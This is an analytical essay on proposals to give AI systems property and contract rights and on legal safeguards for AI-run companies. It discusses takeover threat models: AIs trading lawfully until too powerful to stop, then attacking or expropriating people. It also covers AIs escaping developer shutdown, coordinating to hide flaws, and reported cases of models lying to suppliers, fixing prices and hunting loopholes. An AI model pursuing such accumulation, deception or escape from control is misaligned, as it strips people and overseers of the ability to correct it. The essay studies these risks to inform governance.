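A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers 3. If the sale goes through, each ends up with 3. Without courts, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did, so they would not trade. With courts, whoever cheats has to pay what they owe, and legal costs leave both sides slightly worse off than if they had kept the bargain.

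| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Only the seller performs | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Only the buyer performs | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Both perform | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

An AI might make the same kind of bargain by designing a vaccine in return for computing power. One such trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But the two sides can keep trading unless one attacks, which ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

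| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With rights, an AI does best by trading if it expects humans to trade, but it still does best by attacking if it expects them to attack, since it would otherwise get nothing. Rights therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein would grant them early, while people could still control AIs without concessions, because that would convincingly show that people meant to trade. A single peace treaty would not work, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

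There is some evidence that trade keeps the peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for a long time. In those cities, though, neither group could easily do without the other. Britain exiled Jaja of Opobo despite trading with him.

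### What the model leaves out

Salib called the model "so simple" in a 2025 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. For example, it assumes that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides could predict the day when trade would stop being worthwhile, neither would have a reason to hold back on that day. Each would then want to strike a day earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier day. Salib accepted that conflict would then begin at once.

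The model also assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that peace required more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade were worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 300 to each side, so no number of trades would reach 5,000. The discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade. Software might trade often enough to keep the discount that low, but a small risk of the relationship breaking down at each trade would have the same effect as a discount.

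A more serious problem is that an attacker in the model ends up with 5,000 however late it attacks. A real AI that traded for twenty years before attacking would keep its earnings from those years, and might also seize what humans had earned.

The proposal would also require developers to give up some control, because a right to make contracts would be of little use to an AI whose developer could switch it off for making one. Salib accepts that developers could no longer confine such an AI to their own computers, direct all its work or shut it down at will. An AI that gathers property through a nominee today has no such protection, because people could still shut it down if they found out. The model therefore gives little reason to think that hidden accumulation makes anyone safer.

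### An AI that can buy what it wants

Matthew Barnett, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could steal them, but people might catch it and shut it down. If it could earn money and buy paperclips openly, it would have little reason to take that risk or to hide its goal. Barnett admits that the option of earning money would not restrain an AI that valued theft for its own sake, but expects such AIs to be rare.

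A reader replied in the comments that property rights would only change what the AI is allowed to do. Owning property would get the AI more paperclips, but owning property and committing crimes would get it more still, so it would keep looking for crimes it could get away with. The reader argued that most people never seriously consider theft because they badly want to fit in. If nobody wanted to fit in, even police and judges would need constant watching. Barnett answered that people mostly follow norms because they seldom gain from cheating, and that AIs in the same position would learn to do the same.

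In experiments, recent models running simulated vending businesses lied to suppliers even though they could make money honestly. This is some evidence that having a lawful way to gain wealth wouldn't keep an AI honest. But the models had little to lose by lying, so the results are weaker evidence about an AI with a fortune at stake. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, heavier penalties mostly delayed the discovery of loopholes.

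### Would AIs defend human property to protect their own?

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people having something to sell, and Barnett's relies largely on people's power to punish. The blogger Guive tries to avoid both assumptions in *The case for AI property rights*, arguing that AIs that owned property would respect human property even if human work had become worthless, because each AI would fear that its own property might be taken next.

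Guive compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose state holds about $1 trillion of wealth apart from federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Guive thinks they hold back mainly because no American's property would feel safe afterwards. Russia's rulers did abolish much private property after 1918, but the economy collapsed and Lenin reversed course within a few years.

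Alaska is a weak test because Alaskans are also fellow citizens with relatives in other states and votes in Congress. Guive accepts that affection explains part of the restraint.

Guive also says the argument would fail if a single AI were far ahead of everyone else, because that AI would not need other owners' trust. It would also fail if a group of AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property law, or if they agreed on a rule that protected only AIs. In the January 2026 version of the post, Guive put the chance of AI software rapidly improving itself without extra chips at 5–10%, and expected AIs to join the human economy gradually instead.

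### Property law without people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, think a property rule would probably protect only AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that human law has never recognised the property of animals, and that until fairly recently people often ignored the property of other cultures. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. Similarly, they argue, an AI could take human property without making other AIs worry about their own.

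Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board. They predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, although nobody could say exactly how. They likewise expect AIs to end up with nearly all the power in a world where humans legally own nearly everything but AIs are far more capable.

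An AI could obey the law and trade honestly for years, grow until people could no longer stop it, and only then attack. Salib and Goldstein consider this possibility and answer that the AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before attacking made sense, because it would need to win with almost no losses and have nothing to gain from further trade. They would also attach duties to the AI's rights. It could not improve its own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power.

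Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights could not make a conflict more likely, because without rights a conflict is almost certain. Much of their case depends on that premise. If people could control a fairly capable AI by denying it money and computers, giving it rights would create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI could get resources anyway, by persuading people to help or by copying itself across the internet. That may be true, but an AI that depends on the goodwill of a person holding its money is easier to stop than one with a legal right to that money.

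### Does the AI go on needing people?

Salib and Goldstein hope that human work would stay valuable even if AIs became better at everything. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour but charge only $300, so Alice hires her. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might likewise hire people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

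This works only if hiring people does not use up whatever the AI is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by employing them. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Even where comparative advantage holds, it does not guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares human workers with horses, which people still keep but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Barnett argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human work, might leave people unable to live on what they earned. Salib told AXRP that both outcomes were possible, and that explaining a job to a human might also cost more than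 the work was worth.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with AGI in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, as computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. People might still have jobs, because Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks most human work won't be important enough to be worth automating.

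In Restrepo's model, total output eventually becomes the sum of what computing power and human labour each contribute, and labour's share approaches zero. Wages could still be high, but losing every human worker would reduce output only by that small share. AIs would therefore give up very little by ending their trade with people, and they could gain everything that people owned. This is a theoretical result, not a forecast, but it gives reason to doubt that trade in labour would keep the peace between AIs and people indefinitely.

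People also have land, power stations and computers to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that this gives AIs a reason for peace only until the AIs have acquired these resources. Lawful accumulation therefore gradually weakens the protection it is supposed to provide. An AI that had already leased 300 towns' waterworks would need less from those towns than one still negotiating the leases.

For now, an AI also needs human consent because it cannot own property or go to court itself. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would remove that need. An AI would still depend on people to enforce its claims, at least while judges and police were human.

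### Would other AIs feel threatened?

History offers some evidence on whether taking one group's property makes other owners feel unsafe. Guive points out that conquerors have often left much of the property of the people they conquered alone. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British rule until 1948. But President Andrew Jackson's government forced the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s despite treaties with them. Guive argues that this hurt even the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars with those tribes grew worse.

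But those costs arose in dealings with other tribes. White Americans do not seem to have concluded that their own farms were at risk, and many received Cherokee land through a Georgia lottery. The Cherokee case supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than Guive, because owners can feel safe while the law takes property from others, as long as the two groups are clearly distinguished.

Guive's best answer is that the line between humans and AIs might not be clear. Expropriation has been most thorough where two separate societies suddenly met, as in Tasmania. If AIs instead joined the economy slowly, their property would be mixed with ours. Suppose people owned shares in the company that leased Ellerton's waterworks, and an AI had lent the company money with the lease as collateral. Cancelling every human claim on the company could also damage the AI's loan. AIs might therefore hesitate to expropriate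 people, although they could try to separate the two kinds of claim first.

The answer also depends heavily on how well AIs could coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that they were honest, or build a new AI that they all trusted. Guive doubts that this would solve every problem, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one side could hide a flaw in the jointly built system. Today's models can already cooperate in simple settings in ways that harm other people, as Claude Fable 5 did in its simulated price-fixing cartels. Jointly seizing human property would be much harder to organise, since any AI that expected to lose by it might warn people.

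### Can lawful wealth become control without a breach?

Barnett's critics and defenders both compare AIs to companies. One commenter pointed out that companies and states pursue their own interests quite ruthlessly, yet laws and institutions have directed much of that effort to useful ends. A critic replied that companies also lobby for weaker rules, win over their regulators and put small shops out of business. AIs could do all of this too, and people who need clean air and food would no longer be making the decisions.

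The East India Company is a mixed precedent. Its long record of trade did not stop it from taking power in Bengal, but it needed an army to do so. Wealth alone would not give an AI control while a government could still regulate or buy back its property.

A peaceful settlement could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the benefits of compromise with a hypothetical war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more than that. If the AIs had instead grown rich enough to have a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war, and humans only 8%. Both sides could still do better by settling, but the AIs would insist on at least 72%, which would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. A government that understood this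 might grant the AIs lower taxes or looser limits on ownership whenever they asked, without anyone breaking a law.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to withdraw AIs' rights if something frightening happens, such as a failed takeover. But an AI that grew powerful by leasing waterworks and lending money might never frighten people in this way. People would then have to rely on the duties attached to its rights, and one of these, a ban on buying political influence, would be hard to apply to an AI that acted through an ordinary company.

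## What further safeguards are proposed, and would they work?

Most of the proposed safeguards would make it easier to find out who is behind an AI-run company, or to hold someone liable if it broke the law. They would do much less about a company like Ellerton's tenant, which has a human owner and a valid lease.

### A human in charge of every company

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend that humans control AI systems. Under their proposal, as Markovic summarises it, nobody could form or run a company in a country unless a named person really controlled the company and had to answer for its conduct.

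Requiring a human to have real control of a company would go further than the British rule that a company must have a human director, which Paul satisfies by signing whatever a program sends him. To decide whether Paul had real control, a court might ask whether he could switch the software off, whether he understood the business well enough to know when to do so, and whether he had ever refused to sign anything. Bayern's memberless company would fail this test immediately, as would two companies that own each other, so the requirement would close the widest gap in American company law.

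Making Paul responsible would also change his incentives. American law can already punish managers for things they did not do themselves. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses, because he had the authority to deal with the problem. If a similar rule applied to Paul, he would want a much larger fee or would want to check what he was signing much more carefully.

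Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to stand in as the accountable human. Limiting how many companies one person can answer for would make stand-ins more expensive. India, for example, generally bars anyone from being a director of more than 20 companies at once. But an AI could put 300 leases into a single company and need only one stand-in.

The rule also does little about a director who has real control but never uses it because the AI's proposals have always been good. He would be responsible for the company's crimes, but leasing a waterworks is not a crime. The rule would still help Ellerton somewhat, because a court could give orders to the director, and he could reject an alarming proposal from the AI.

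### Naming the owners

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to ensure that their authorities can find out who really owns or controls each company (its beneficial owner). Disclosure addresses LoPucki's complaint that governments often don't know this. It could also show Ellerton that the same person owned both the fund that bought its lease and the company that lied to it.

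The United States came close to having such a system. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies, roughly 32 million by the Treasury's estimate, to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only certain foreign companies still have to report, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). An AI's Marshall Islands company might have to file if it registered to do business in New York, but a Delaware LLC doing the same business would not.

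Hoel and Aguirre suggest that updated FATF standards could cut AI-run companies off from banks. The standards do need updating, because they were written as if there were always a human to find. Under them, a bank that cannot identify anyone who owns or controls a company should record the company's senior manager instead. At a company controlled by software, that could be Paul, and the bank's file would look complete. To catch such a company, a bank would have to treat the lack of a human controller as a warning sign.

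Disclosure also depends on honest answers, and a nominee can lie. Even an honest answer may not help. Ellerton's tenant, for example, has a real owner who leaves every decision to an AI. A register would name that owner correctly, but the AI would still make the decisions.

### Registering the agents

Hoel and Aguirre also want a national registry that would give each AI agent a number, like a licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar registry. A registry would help most with agents that have no apparent human operator, like the program that ordered boilers on its own account, because the dealer's software could refuse any order without a valid number. If leases also had to carry these numbers, a regulator could notice the same number on 300 leases.

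AI agents are harder to number than cars. A licence plate works because a car remains a single object, but it can be hard to say how many plates a group of AI agents should have. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to look for better connections. Three months later, the FBI asks why his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

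People can also run open-source models on their own computers without registering them. Arbel and colleagues expect that many businesses would not check an agent's registration unless the law required it. Some customers and sellers prefer anonymity, others would rather not know, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check beforehand. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register and businesses to check that they have. They might also make a business that failed to check share liability for the harm the agent caused.

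Registration shows who is responsible for an agent, but not why the agent acted. Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Readable reasoning could have helped Ellerton prove that the AI noticed the typing error in the town's lease, if the AI had written that down. But a company's reasoning logs might run to billions of documents, so the town would probably need another AI to search them. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect what led to its decision.

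### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues think that holding people responsible will not be enough, because nobody can foresee or supervise everything an agent does. They want the law to influence the AI itself by taking away the money and computing power it needs if it misbehaves. That only works if the penalty falls on the right AI. They compare the problem to punishing identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does wrong, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishment will never deter Betty.

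Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. Humans form the company and disclose that they own it. Any later change of ownership takes effect only when it is on the public record.
2. The government issues the company a secret digital key, which goes to an AI manager.
3. The manager can give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, or reading files without changing them.
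4. Anyone dealing with one of these AIs checks its digital signature against a public registry, which can also show what the AI is allowed to do.
5. Whatever an AI does with a valid permission counts as the company's own act. The company cannot argue that the AI went too far.

This would solve Maria's problem with the ten boilers. If her A-corp's agent had permission to spend only $2,000, the dealer's software would automatically reject the $15,000 order. Websites already use similar technology to prove their identity to browsers.

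The key is also meant to give the AI manager a reason to be careful. Whatever its goal, the manager needs the A-corp's money and computing power. If the manager gives wide powers to an AI with a different goal, that AI may spend the money on its own projects or lose the company's assets by breaking the law. For example, an AI that is supposed to book a flight to Istanbul should not give full access to a copy of itself that wants to book one to Copenhagen. Some managers will misjudge this, but their companies will waste money and fail, so Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, which the law can deter with fines.

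Nobody has tested this with a real company, though Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing penalties. But a fine gives an AI no reason to stop looking for gaps in the rules, only a reason to avoid breaking them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, much heavier penalties mostly delayed the discovery of loopholes.

An A-corp's goals can be consistent without being good. A manager that wanted control of a region's water would have the same reason to keep out AIs with different goals, including any that might have refused to help or warned somebody. Excluding those AIs makes the company easier to deter, but it could also make a misaligned company more united.

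An AI could also run many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues describe a second pair of twins who are happy as long as either of them succeeds. Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and give her own property to Betty before a court can take it. Companies under one AI's control could do the same, as Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations do when they move assets to sister companies. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage this, but that cost would probably be small compared with a $10 million lease.

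The human owner is a stronger check, because an owner could take all the company's money as dividends and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the owner of a profitable A-corp might let the AI spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would have little reason to interfere, just as Maria would have little reason to stop an agent that resold her boilers at a profit.

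Arbel and colleagues consider an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. They argue that an A-corp keeps its property where the authorities can find and confiscate it, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profit from. But American governments generally cannot confiscate property without paying for it unless there has been a crime. The argument about other A-corps, like Salib and Goldstein's earlier proposal, relies on trade to keep the peace and has the same weaknesses.

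The revocable key is more useful. If a government stopped recognising it, the A-corp could no longer sign a contract or sell anything, whereas no government can cancel the key to a bitcoin address.

### Should the law allow AI-run companies or ban them?

According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) objects to AI-run companies because the AI would get all the rights that companies have gained over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. A ban would address this more directly than the American laws against AI personhood, which don't cover companies.

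A ban could fail if companies hid the AI's role behind a stand-in or registered in a country that allowed AI-run companies. Arbel and colleagues answer the same objection to their own plan by pointing out that governments can control access to American markets and to computing power. That answer also supports a ban, because a government that could make every AI-run company register as an A-corp could probably also refuse to let such companies trade.

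CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), by the inventors of the A-corp, argues that AI agents will enter the economy anyway, either anonymously or under legally identifiable names. It criticises Argentina's bill for requiring little more than the word "Automated" in a company's name. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents caused, but without a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, a victim might not know which company to sue.

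This argument is good for fraud and accidents, where the victim's main difficulty is finding a defendant. It is weaker for Ellerton, which knows which company leases its waterworks. For lawful accumulation, the A-corp would provide better records but also give AIs easier access to property and contracts. A ban avoids that trade-off, but only if officials can tell who really makes a company's decisions.

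*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a compromise in which AIs would run operating companies with narrow purposes, inside a holding company that humans control and that bears the final liability. A trial with limited companies in the European Union is in preparation. The narrow purpose can restrain a company that breaks no other law. For example, a company set up to run a café could not lease a reservoir, however good the price. But the humans at the holding company could set up another company to lease the reservoir, and might do so if the AI recommended it.

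### Agents that refuse to break the law

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed law-following AI. In Brensing's summary, developers would design AI agents as "legal actors" with a duty to refuse unlawful instructions. This would help where punishment does not work, because an agent that followed the law for its own sake would not weigh the profit from breaking a rule against the fine. It also would not lie to suppliers or fix prices, which models have done in simulated businesses.

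A law-following AI could not object to Ellerton's lease, because the lease is legal. Its contracts would even be harder to undo than a dishonest AI's, since nobody could show fraud. Liu and colleagues' model also looked for loopholes while obeying the rules.

Developers could instead teach agents to respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. That might stop an AI from exploiting some loopholes, but it would leave the AI to decide what the legislators had meant. The AI would probably still sign Ellerton's lease, since few laws are meant to stop a company from leasing one town's waterworks. Legislators would first have to pass a law meant to stop a company from leasing 300 of them.

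Law-following AI would matter more once a government decided to act. If New York bought back the waterworks, a law-following AI would hand over the controls and explain how they worked. It would also pay new taxes and obey an order to close its companies. A state that could rely on such compliance would lose much less by letting AIs own property.

Training that failed to give an AI the intended goals might also fail to give it real respect for the law. In most tests, an AI that obeyed the law only because it feared being caught would look the same as one that respected it, but the first might stop obeying once the government depended on it. Even an AI that sincerely respected the law could lobby for laws that suited it.

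### Claims against the agent's own property

If someone suffers harm from an AI that has no owner, or whose owner has disappeared, there may be nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues would therefore let courts hear claims against the AI itself, as they do against ships, whose owners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies. If no owner comes to defend a ship, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could use an AI's money to pay its victims.

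American courts already have a similar procedure, which they used against the casks of wine, but they could not use it to seize bitcoin if the AI had hidden the key. Brensing quotes Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who think that if agents could be sued in their own name, they would need assets that a court could seize. That would help victims, but it could also let an AI own property, which no major legal system now allows.

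A claim against an AI's property also requires a victim with a legal complaint. If the AI had paid for everything it held and kept its promises, nobody would have a reason to bring a claim.

### California's rule on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it on its own. If Maria's agent managed her building and turned off a tenant's heating in January, she could not escape liability by blaming the software. The law rules out the kind of argument Air Canada made about its chatbot, and it requires no new registry or type of company.

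Under AB 316, the tenant would still have to prove the rest of the case, and Maria could still use other defences, for example that she could not have foreseen what happened. AB 316 also helps only if there is someone to sue and a harm that the law recognises. It would not help against a program that nobody is running. Nor would it help a household that pays more for water under a valid contract, because that household has no legal claim.

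AB 316 may still help indirectly. If developers and owners cannot blame the AI, developers have more reason to test what it does when told to make money, and owners have more reason to read what it signs.

### Matching the safeguards to the five conditions

Few of these proposals address the last condition, that an AI's claims together give it control. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps would accumulate resources, and suggest that voters could respond by taxing them, keeping AIs out of critical sectors, or allowing an A-corp to grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behavior. These limits would protect Ellerton's region better than the A-corp itself would, because they would apply even if every lease was honest. A government could enforce them only if it knew which companies AIs really controlled, so it would also need some of the disclosure rules.

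The table shows whether each safeguard would make it harder for an AI to meet each condition.

| Safeguard | Status | 1. Hold claims or control a holder | 2. Acquire many | 3. Survive challenge | 4. Keep enforcement | 5. Reach control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible human | Proposed | Yes, unless a stand-in takes the role | Slightly | No | Partly | No |
| Disclosure of owners | In force in many countries; narrowed in the US | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
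| Agent registry | Proposed | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| A-corp | Proposed, untested | No, easier | No, easier | Partly | Partly, by cancelling the key | No |
| Ban on AI-run companies | Proposed | Yes, if officials can detect them | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Law-following AI | Proposed, untested | No | Slightly | No, easier | Yes, if the obedience is real | No |
| Claims against an agent's property | In force for ships; untested for AI | No | No | Partly | No | No |
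| AB 316 | In force in California | Slightly | No | No | No | No |
| Limits on size or sector | Proposed | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
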